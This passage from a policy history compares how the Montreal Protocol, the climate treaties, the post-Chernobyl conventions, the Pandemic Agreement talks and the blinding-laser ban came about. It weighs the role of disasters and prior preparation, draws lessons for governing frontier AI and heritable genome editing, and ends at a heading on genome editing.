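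In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift intact up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. Two other scientists had suggested a year earlier that chlorine there would destroy ozone in a chain reaction. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule, returns to its original state after a further reaction, and goes on to break up thousands more. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer.

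Some governments acted before anyone had detected any loss of ozone. In 1977 the US Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. The following year the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and Canada, Norway and Sweden introduced similar bans. Spray cans were the easiest use to give up, because manufacturers could switch to another propellant or a pump. World CFC consumption fell for a few years and then rose again as other uses grew.

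When the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) opened international talks in 1982, the two main camps each came to favour what they had already done at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays. The European Community had capped its production capacity and wanted others to do the same, which would have left its factories room to produce more.

In March 1985, delegates in Vienna settled for the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement on research, monitoring and cooperation. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, many people were disappointed because it contained no limits on CFCs. But the delegates also adopted a resolution that let UNEP start negotiations on a protocol.

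### Did the ozone hole bring about the Montreal Protocol?

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported in the journal *Nature* that ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower in early spring than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish such a strange result. The loss had gone unnoticed in American satellite data because the software treated readings that low as errors.

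Many accounts say that this "ozone hole" frightened governments into signing the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. IISD writes that the discovery spurred them on. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says that world leaders acted quickly after the discovery, but could do so only because of the Vienna resolution.

Benedick, by contrast, says that during the negotiations most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly that did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Those models predicted no global loss of ozone for at least twenty years at existing emission levels, and thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss over the middle latitudes. He therefore describes the Montreal Protocol as preventive action rather than a response to a harmful event.

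Much of the record supports him. States had authorised the talks before they knew about the ozone hole, and its discovery did not win over the treaty's main opponents. The British government resisted strong controls and in 1985 stopped paying for the Antarctic mission that had found the hole. American chemical companies paid instead, because they wanted to settle the question one way or the other. European officials continued to rely on data from a few producers. Benedick's team once found an official European Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer. In Washington, officials who opposed the treaty claimed that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed helped persuade President Reagan to back strong controls.

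Proof of what caused the ozone hole came only after the Montreal Protocol was signed. While delegates were finishing the text, an expedition was measuring the chemistry of the hole, but its first results came out about two weeks too late to influence the text. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, were responsible. The panel also found that ozone had thinned slightly over North America, Europe and much of Asia between 1969 and 1986, so the damage had begun before the protocol was signed.

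The treaty's 1987 text would have halved CFC use in industrial countries by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. If fear of the ozone hole had been the main reason for the treaty, states would probably have chosen severe limits at the start.

However, Benedick was defending his own treaty eighteen years later and wanted to persuade senators that governments can act before the evidence is complete, so his account is not neutral. He also calls the hole "alarming". In September 1986, sixteen months after the paper in *Nature*, a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls, and formal talks began that December. The hole may well have influenced both.

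The companies had other reasons. About 150 scientists had just completed an international assessment that made the theory harder to dismiss. An environmental group had also sued the Environmental Protection Agency to make it regulate CFCs under the 1977 law. American companies therefore faced possible limits at home that their foreign competitors would escape, while a treaty would at least limit those competitors too.

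The ozone hole probably drew attention to negotiations that states had already agreed to hold, but saying that it triggered the original treaty overstates its role. *The Battle of Montreal* (2019), a history of the talks, gives much of the credit for the treaty to American diplomacy and UNEP's leadership. The discovery of what caused the hole led to the full phase-out.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

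Under the protocol's first limits, industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by a fifth and finally by half. For three halons, they agreed only to a freeze. By the time the protocol entered into force in January 1989, Benedick and his colleagues knew that these cuts were too small. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level before the ozone there suddenly collapsed, and the models had not predicted such a threshold. Scientists now calculated that the hole would be permanent if chlorine merely stopped rising.

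The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol included ways to update it. Panels of independent experts regularly review the science, the available technology and the costs. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the new limit binds every party without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that accept it. The parties have extended the list from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

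The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and buying some of their products that contained CFCs. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer customers and suppliers.

Poorer countries needed a different reason to join. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "rich man's problem". The 1987 text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to pay developing countries' added costs of switching to other chemicals. They promised a fund of $160 million for the first three years, rising to as much as $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992, and every country is now a party.

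The availability of substitutes for CFCs only partly explains why the treaty was possible, though historians often give it as the reason. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, and in 1986 it said that some could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Benedick says the first targets were beyond the best technology of the time. Companies could see from the treaty that the market for CFCs would shrink, which made research into alternatives profitable.

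Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. AT&T found it could clean circuit boards with a chemical derived from citrus fruit, and IBM and Motorola redesigned some processes so they needed no CFCs. The cost was much lower than most people had predicted. Falkner (2005), a study of business's role in the treaty, cites the episode as evidence that global companies can help solve environmental problems as well as cause them.

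Some of the new chemicals, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce them. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

The ozone layer is recovering, though slowly, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Those dates come from a 2022 assessment. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research suggesting that space debris and leaks of chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

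The ozone hole's size in any one year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery, because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since the early 1990s. In 2026 an unusually strong ring of Antarctic winds produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency. Its scientists calculate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at the peak levels they reached around the year 2000.

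### Climate agreements from Rio to Paris

Climate negotiators copied the ozone method. In 1987 Benedick recommended that the United States propose a formal international body to assess climate science, like the one for ozone. Some officials who disliked environmental rules supported the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the scientists. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988.

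At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. It commits them to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate and to meet regularly, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, it does not bind them to reduce their emissions. The United States ratified it within months, and it entered into force in 1994.

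At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties decided to negotiate stronger commitments, but only for rich countries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set those countries binding targets that added up to a cut of about 5% from 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. The European Union had to cut its emissions by 8%, while Russia only had to keep them from rising above the 1990 level. A country could also meet its target by buying emission allowances from another. China, India and other developing countries had no targets.

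In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set limits for rich countries alone or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and in March 2001 the Bush administration announced that the United States would not join. The protocol needed ratification by countries responsible for 55% of the rich countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, it could not reach that level until Russia ratified, which delayed its entry into force until 2005.

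Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. In December 2011 the government gave notice that it would withdraw. The environment minister said that buying enough allowances to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, two weeks before the period for meeting the target ended. The protocol's targets were legally binding, but a state that was going to miss its target could withdraw.

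Governments had meanwhile set a 2009 deadline for a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would cover more countries. At the Copenhagen conference that December, they could not agree on binding targets. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord under which countries would list their own pledges. A few governments objected, and because the conference worked by consensus, it could only "take note" of the accord.

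The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept national pledges and put them into a treaty. The parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement binds each country to submit a pledge every five years, report on its emissions and accept a review of its progress. However, each country chooses its own target and does not break the agreement by missing it. The committee that oversees compliance can advise countries but cannot punish them.

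The American Senate was an important reason for this design. In the last hours of the conference, the American delegation found that a sentence on rich countries' targets used "shall" where it had expected "should". The stronger word might have created a new legal duty that required the Senate's consent, so the organisers changed it. The agreement entered into force in less than a year, compared with more than seven years for the Kyoto Protocol.

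These steps are hard to connect to any single disaster. The 1992 convention followed a scientific assessment and the very hot American summer of 1988. The Paris conference followed a joint announcement by the United States and China in 2014, at a time when wind and solar power were getting cheaper. The European heatwave of 2003 killed tens of thousands of people but did not lead to a new treaty. In November 2013, Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines, days before the annual climate conference opened in Warsaw. Delegates there set up a body to deal with loss and damage in vulnerable countries but agreed to no new emissions cuts.

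Part of the reason is that storms and heatwaves happened before the climate changed, so opponents could always call the latest one natural. Benedick thinks some campaigners also did harm by exaggerating the danger after 1988, because the American public lost interest when the worst consequences did not appear soon.

### The climate agreements in late 2026

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump withdrew late in his first term, and President Biden rejoined in 2021. The United Nations' notice of the second withdrawal, *United States of America* (2025), gives the effective date as 27 January 2026. No other country has left, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*.

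The United States is also leaving the 1992 convention. Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2026, which no president had done before. It will take effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to return to the agreement would have to rejoin both. Lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

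The remaining parties have carried on since the United States left. Gelles and Friedman (2026) reported in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that 197 nations sent representatives to the November conference in Antalya, Turkey, while the United States stayed away for the second year in a row. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, judged that the meeting produced few meaningful commitments.

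UNEP's Emissions Gap Report of October 2026, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), compares what countries have promised with what the Paris goals require. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Warming will now pass 1.5°C whatever governments do. In the best case UNEP still considers possible, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then decline.

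| Change in emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the best remaining case | −18% | −45% |
| Promised, if countries keep every pledge | −5% to −8% | −11% to −15% |

Only about two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges, according to the UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Even if countries kept all their promises, the world would warm by 2.6°C this century. This estimate is 0.3°C higher than last year's, and UNEP partly blames the United States for abandoning its pledge (Harlan, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, 2026). Under current policies, warming would reach 2.8°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

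The agreements may still have done some good. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. UNEP finds that climate policies have had real effects and that solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without the Paris Agreement.

### Why one problem was easier than the other

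Cutting CFCs cost far less than cutting fossil fuels. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly from cancer deaths avoided. By the same estimate, the United States would have gained even if it had been the only country to cut CFCs. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so cutting them affects almost every industry. Most of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to other countries.

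A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could therefore negotiate with the producers and count their output. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from power stations, cars, farms and forests in every country.

The companies that made ozone-depleting chemicals could sell the substitutes too, so they had something to gain from the phase-out. A coal company does not usually have the skills to make solar panels, and at the time of Kyoto solar power was far too expensive to replace coal. Solar power has since become much cheaper, which may help explain why emissions have grown more slowly in recent years.

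CFCs and carbon dioxide both do most of their harm long after their release, and in both cases governments had to ask people to pay now for a benefit later. This delay alone therefore does not explain why the outcomes differed. Scientists proved ozone loss within fourteen years of the first hypothesis, while the parties could still prevent most of the damage, and traced it to a single group of chemicals. By contrast, evidence of climate change accumulated gradually, and by the time most governments accepted it, their economies had invested in fossil fuels for decades more.

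Some of these advantages are clearer now than they were in the 1980s. European, Japanese and Soviet officials insisted there were no affordable alternatives to CFCs, and Benedick says a treaty seemed unlikely. Forecasts of what a limit will cost can be badly wrong, especially when they come from the companies that would have to comply with it.

### What AI and genome editing have in common with these cases

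| | CFCs in 1987 | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI | Heritable editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of restraint | Small for most economies | Very large | Large and growing | Small, except for a few couples |
| Producers | A few dozen companies | Every country | A few companies, probably more later | Potentially many clinics |
| Substitutes | Within a few years | Costly until recently | Narrower AI, for some uses | Embryo screening, in nearly every case |
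| Delay before harm appears | Decades | Decades | Unknown | Years to generations |

Frontier AI resembles CFCs mainly in that few companies make it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, stresses how much control a few private companies have over what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards. Governments could negotiate with so few companies, as they did with the chemical industry. This advantage may not last, because the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling.

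In other respects AI is closer to fossil fuels than to CFCs. Many industries want it, and the countries that lead in it would lose most from a limit. A company that stopped developing frontier models could sell narrower systems for medicine or driving, but these would not do everything a general-purpose model can. It is not obvious how an AI company could profit from the end of frontier AI the way DuPont could profit from the end of CFCs. AI also has a military value that CFCs lacked, so a government that suspected cheating would have to worry about falling behind militarily as well as losing sales.

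AI also lacks the expert agreement that helped in both the ozone and climate cases. Chesterman points out that climate action is difficult even though the problem moves slowly and the scientific consensus is fairly clear, whereas AI moves fast and has no such consensus. Today's evidence that superintelligence is dangerous looks more like the ozone theory of 1974 than the proof of 1988. Governments banned CFC sprays before they had that proof, but spray cans were easy to give up. The sudden collapse of Antarctic ozone also shows that a period without visible harm is weak evidence of safety, and people who fear advanced AI make the same argument about today's models.

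Heritable editing shares the two features that probably helped the ozone negotiators most. Countries would give up little by restricting it, and nearly all couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease could already use embryo screening instead. Enforcement would be harder than with CFCs, because many fertility clinics could acquire the necessary skills and customs officers would have no bulk product to look for.

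Heritable editing also differs from both atmospheric problems in who is harmed. CFCs released in one country thin the ozone layer over all the others, so no country could protect itself alone. A national ban on heritable editing protects children born in that country even if its neighbours allow it. A treaty would mainly have to deal with patients and doctors who travel abroad to avoid the ban, and with edited people who later have children in other countries.

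## When disasters and near misses lead to treaties

The draft of the 1963 test ban existed before the Cuban missile crisis, and governments had authorised the ozone talks before anyone knew of the ozone hole. Comparing incidents that are otherwise alike helps show how much this preparation matters. Nuclear power has had three famous reactor accidents under the same international agency, and only one quickly led to a treaty.

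### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, based on interviews with American officials and lobbyists, describes three processes that run largely separately. Officials come to see something as a problem, perhaps because of a disaster. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anybody wants them. The politics shift with elections, public opinion and pressure from interest groups. When all three favour a change, a policy window opens briefly, and somebody with a proposal and good connections, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, has a chance to get it adopted.

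Some opportunities to make policy come at a known date, such as when a law is up for renewal or when an older treaty is about to expire, as happened before New START.

In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, the American political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a "focusing event" as one that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, concentrated in one place or group, and known to officials and the public at about the same time. A single storm can fit this definition, but global warming is too gradual.

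Birkland found that the US Congress's response to a disaster depended on more than the attention it drew. After earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for measures to reduce future damage. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims.

Both theories come from American domestic politics. A treaty is harder, because the politics must be favourable in several capitals at once.

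### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small releases of radiation had no detectable health effects. The accident still led to sweeping changes in operator training, emergency planning and control room design in the United States. The industry also set up its own body to oversee safety, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

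Regulators abroad studied the accident and changed their own rules. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that the accident also sped up plans for the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, to send expert teams to review power plant safety. These reviews began in 1982 and took place only at the host country's request. Retraining American operators did not require a treaty, and the accident had not harmed any neighbouring country.

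The accident did prompt the IAEA to write guidelines on how states should share information and help one another in a nuclear emergency, according to *The IAEA Emergency Response System*. The guidelines on assistance came out in January 1984. Experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which followed a year later. These guidelines advised neighbouring states to agree in advance on what to report, whom to call at any hour, and what data to send. The idea predates the accident, and IAEA Bulletin (1986) traces it to a Nordic agreement of 1963 and to model treaties that the agency sent its members in 1967.

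On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose the accident. On 21 May the IAEA's board called for two treaties, one on giving warning and one on emergency aid. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) reports that experts from 62 states drafted both between 21 July and 15 August. A special conference adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and 50 countries signed the same day.

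The experts could work so fast because they had the guidelines to work from, which advised states to report a release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The first article of the warning treaty uses the same phrase and adds "for another State". The Soviet Union had helped write the guidelines, so its diplomats already knew the terms.

The warning treaty also needed the consent of only three states to take effect. It did so on 27 October 1986, a month after adoption, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The treaty on aid took effect in February 1987.

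Negotiating this quickly produced a modest text, which Hans Blix, who led the IAEA, called "the common denominator that was achievable today". A state must report an accident "forthwith", but only if contamination is likely to cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The Netherlands wanted states to report every accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference referred that proposal to the IAEA's board for later discussion, as the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported. The duty to report does not cover nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers separately promised to disclose weapons accidents that might affect a neighbour.

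The treaty might not have helped in April 1986. The head of the Soviet delegation maintained that his government had been slow to report the accident because it did not grasp how large it was or that fallout would leave the country. If so, officials would not have known they had anything to report. Blix still thought the treaty added something, since "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

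Blix also said that the agency would consider compulsory minimum standards for reactor safety. It already had voluntary codes, so the drafters would again have had something to work from. But states did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, eight years after the disaster, whereas they had adopted the treaty on warnings within months. The convention mostly contains general principles, which members apply at home and then discuss when they review one another's reports. Safety standards can require expensive work on every reactor a country owns, while a duty to warn costs almost nothing until something goes wrong.

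In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima in Japan to melt down, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. Afterwards, some governments wanted compulsory international reviews of nuclear plants. The IAEA's staff wrote several drafts of an action plan, and Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) described how these grew weaker over the summer as the agency sought a compromise.

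The board adopted the plan that September. The plan "strongly encouraged" states to accept outside reviews, but a review still took place only if the host country requested it. Canada called the draft timid, and Germany had wanted clearer commitments. A diplomat quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011) named Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Argentina as the main opponents of a stronger role for the agency. The United States was also content to leave safety to national regulators.

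Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The amendment would have required states to design new plants to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination, and to apply the same objective when improving existing ones. Swissinfo reported that American and Russian envoys both worked against the proposal, even though the crisis in Ukraine had badly damaged relations between their countries. The Japan Times (2015) reported that opponents also argued the amendment would stall in national parliaments.

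In February 2015 the members concluded that they could not agree on the amendment and instead adopted a declaration calling for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to existing plants. IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland* (2015) reproduces the text. The chairman, Rafael Grossi, defended the outcome because he feared that an amendment would leave some members with stricter duties than others. He also pointed out that nearly all members with nuclear plants had reassessed the plants' safety, or promised to, without a new legal duty. The lack of a new treaty after Fukushima, as after Three Mile Island, does not mean that governments did nothing.

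### Five proposed conditions

People who study how an AI disaster might lead to a treaty have proposed five conditions that make one more likely: a competent international institution already exists, the cause of the incident is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are aligned, and a solution is ready.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA |
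| Clear cause | Yes | Source clear, mechanism disputed | Yes |
| Serious harm across borders | No | Yes | Little |
| Aligned interests | No demand for a treaty | On warning and aid | No |
| Ready solution | Voluntary reviews | Guidelines on warning and aid | Draft rules on reviews and design |
| Result within a year | National reforms | Two binding treaties | Voluntary plan |

The IAEA existed throughout, so it cannot explain why the results differed. It may still have been necessary, because without it Western and Soviet diplomats would have had to agree in 1986 on who should convene the talks and whose experts to trust.

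Whether the cause was clear does not explain the difference either. Experts took several years to settle why the Chernobyl reactor exploded, but the drafters of a warning treaty only needed to know which reactor the fallout came from, and everyone knew that.

Harm across borders better fits how governments responded to the three accidents. Swedish, German and Polish officials had to deal with fallout from Chernobyl, a plant they did not control, and wanted a right to be told about such accidents. Fukushima's radiation was detectable in other countries but did little harm there.

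Aligned interests also fit, but this condition is partly circular because observers often judge whether governments' interests were aligned by whether they reached an agreement. To predict an agreement, observers would have to measure those interests beforehand, for example by asking what each government would have to pay or give up. That test works fairly well here, since the United States and Russia had many existing reactors to protect from costly new rules, and Russia also exported reactors.

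A ready solution was plainly not enough after Fukushima, because the opponents had texts in front of them and disliked what they read.

### COVID-19 and the unfinished Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 met several of the conditions. The WHO already existed, and the disease harmed every country. States also had binding International Health Regulations, which they had strengthened after the 2003 SARS outbreak. Yet governments did not decide to negotiate a new agreement until December 2021, nearly two years into the pandemic.

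The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. The United States, which had already announced that it would leave the organisation, took no part in the final talks. The agreement is meant to be legally binding, but countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens. Sixty countries must then ratify it before it takes effect.

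Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and the virus's genetic sequence, so that scientists elsewhere could develop tests, drugs and vaccines. In return, manufacturers would supply some of these products to the WHO for countries that need them. Poorer states have reason to insist on receiving a share. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of bird flu because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

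In May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two designs under discussion that July, one proposed by African states and the other by the European Union. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and binding contracts, but they differ on where to keep samples and genetic data, on what terms to share them, and when a company's duty to give something in return begins.

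A session in September ended without consensus, and even the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" was still under discussion. That month one of the agreement's architects warned against further delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). But some delegations told the campaign group Third World Network that there was no reason to rush when so much was at stake (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After another round in November, governments repeated that they aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

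Disagreement over who gets vaccines, and on what terms, is holding up the annex. The origin of the virus also remains disputed, and that dispute soured relations between the United States and China, but settling it would not resolve the disagreement over vaccines.

The older health regulations were easier to improve. States amended them in 2024, a year before the new agreement. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, because changes to the regulations bind WHO members unless they object in time. *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026), a statement from the Independent Panel, which reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, credits the amendments with better detection of health threats and better access to money and medical supplies.

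The number of deaths is a poor predictor of how fast states act. States adopted the two treaties five months after the Chernobyl explosion, which had killed 31 workers and firefighters by then. COVID-19 killed millions, but the new agreement is still not open for signature almost seven years after the disease appeared.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 states agreed to ban the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. No army was known to have used such lasers on the battlefield. The ban is a protocol to a 1980 convention on inhumane conventional weapons. Armies may still use other lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle an enemy, and accidentally blinding someone with one of these does not break the ban.

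*Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, calls the protocol on blinding laser weapons a major exception, because states have banned most weapons only after seeing what they do in war. No disaster prompted it. Sweden had raised the subject in the 1980s, and the Red Cross held meetings of military, legal and medical experts between 1989 and 1991. A conference to review the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was due in 1995, mainly because of landmines. That gave campaigners a scheduled meeting where governments would already be discussing cruel weapons.

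The ban on blinding lasers may have succeeded because the weapon had little military value. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead, and dazzling lasers remain legal. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that military value matters more than anything else in whether states want to restrict a weapon, but they think it too simple to say that only useless weapons can be banned. They argue that states also weigh how horrible a weapon is, and find a limit easier to keep if it is simple and its parties can tell whether others comply.

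Some armies did see a use for blinding lasers. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and cancelled it only in the month of the ban. A Chinese manufacturer was advertising a similar weapon for export. The weapons' low military value helps explain why no great power blocked the protocol, but not why anyone wrote it, since many weapons of little military value have no treaty of their own.

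Horror at the injuries motivated the ban on blinding laser weapons. Army doctors can treat a bullet wound, but they could do little for a soldier whose retinas a laser had burned. People could understand what permanent blindness would mean for a young man's life without seeing such casualties. This may be the most important difference from frontier AI, where experts disagree about what the harm would look like. A child injured by heritable editing is easier to imagine, so campaigners against it are better placed than those concerned about AI to argue for a ban in advance.

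The same conference failed to agree on landmines that October, though mines were killing and maiming thousands of people a year. Many armies had large stocks of mines and relied on them to defend borders. In May 1996 the conference settled for tighter restrictions. Governments that wanted a total ban then negotiated one outside the convention, but the United States, Russia and China still have not joined the resulting Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. The major military powers accepted a ban on blinding lasers more readily than one on mines, despite the well-documented harm from mines, because the lasers were not yet in their arsenals.

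### What famous cases can show

These cases are all well known, which makes them a biased sample. Historians write more about incidents that changed something than about accidents that led to nothing, so a collection of famous incidents will make shocks look more influential than they are.

A fairer test would start with every incident of a given size. Experts usually put seven accidents at level five or above on the IAEA's one-to-seven scale. They are Chalk River in Canada in 1952, Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and Windscale in Britain in 1957, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the 1987 contamination from an abandoned radiotherapy machine in Goiânia, Brazil, and Fukushima. Only Chernobyl led to a binding global treaty within a year. Windscale's fallout reached continental Europe, but the IAEA was only a few months old. Kyshtym could not have moved other governments at the time because the Soviet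 Union kept it secret for decades.

Other industries have similar gaps. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. States adopted a labour convention on major industrial accidents nine years later, but few have ratified it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Moscow blamed on tainted meat until 1992. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspectors.

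How long a treaty took also depends on the starting date chosen. The treaties after Chernobyl took five months counted from the explosion, but 23 years counted from the Nordic agreement of 1963. Project Ploughshares found that all six arms treaties it reviewed had weaker predecessors. Long preparation is so common that it is weak evidence that preparation helps treaties succeed, unless failed treaties had less of it. The Swiss amendment failed despite more than a year of formal preparation.

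Four cases are also too few to test five conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and three reactor accidents and a pandemic cover at most four. Because the conditions come from much the same cases that writers use to illustrate them, their good fit is not surprising.

Given those limits, the record suggests only that incidents speed up prepared agreements more reliably than they create new ones. Chernobyl led governments to turn existing guidelines into treaties, and COVID-19 led them to amend the existing health regulations sooner than it produced a working new agreement. The Cuban missile crisis helped revive a test ban that had already been drafted. But preparation did not overcome the objections of governments that expected to lose heavily, as after Fukushima. Advocates who have a draft ready for AI or heritable genome editing would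 therefore also need to know which governments would lose from it and what might change their minds.

### Narrow, hasty and misdirected rules

A treaty prompted by a shock may still address the wrong part of the problem, because negotiators in a hurry tend to choose undemanding measures that are already drafted. After Chernobyl, they first agreed on rules for reporting future accidents and left rules that might prevent them until later.

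Haste also leads to mistakes about causes. John Ahearne, a former head of the American nuclear regulator, said in an interview quoted by Diplomatic Courier that after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl it took several years of analysis to know what could have prevented the accident. In 1986 the Soviet Union blamed Chernobyl mostly on the plant's operators, and an IAEA expert group largely accepted this. In 1992 the group revised its report and gave much more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly raise the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down. A detailed safety treaty written in the autumn of 1986 might have concentrated on operator training and left out the design of the control rods.

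Governments can misdirect their response at home too. Within three months of Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants by 2022, although it faces no comparable risk from tsunamis. Coal plants replaced part of the lost nuclear power, and air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Some Germans had opposed nuclear energy for decades, and the accident gave them a window for a policy they already wanted. Kingdon's theory allows for this, since the proposal that is ready may not fit the problem.

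After a disaster or near miss, the chance to agree on a treaty may last only months, but a proper investigation can take years. States can agree at once on duties that do not depend on what caused the event, such as warning other countries, preserving evidence and letting outside experts examine it. They can leave technical limits to a later protocol and set a date for negotiating it before public attention moves on.

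## Genome editing: the law before and after the first edited babies

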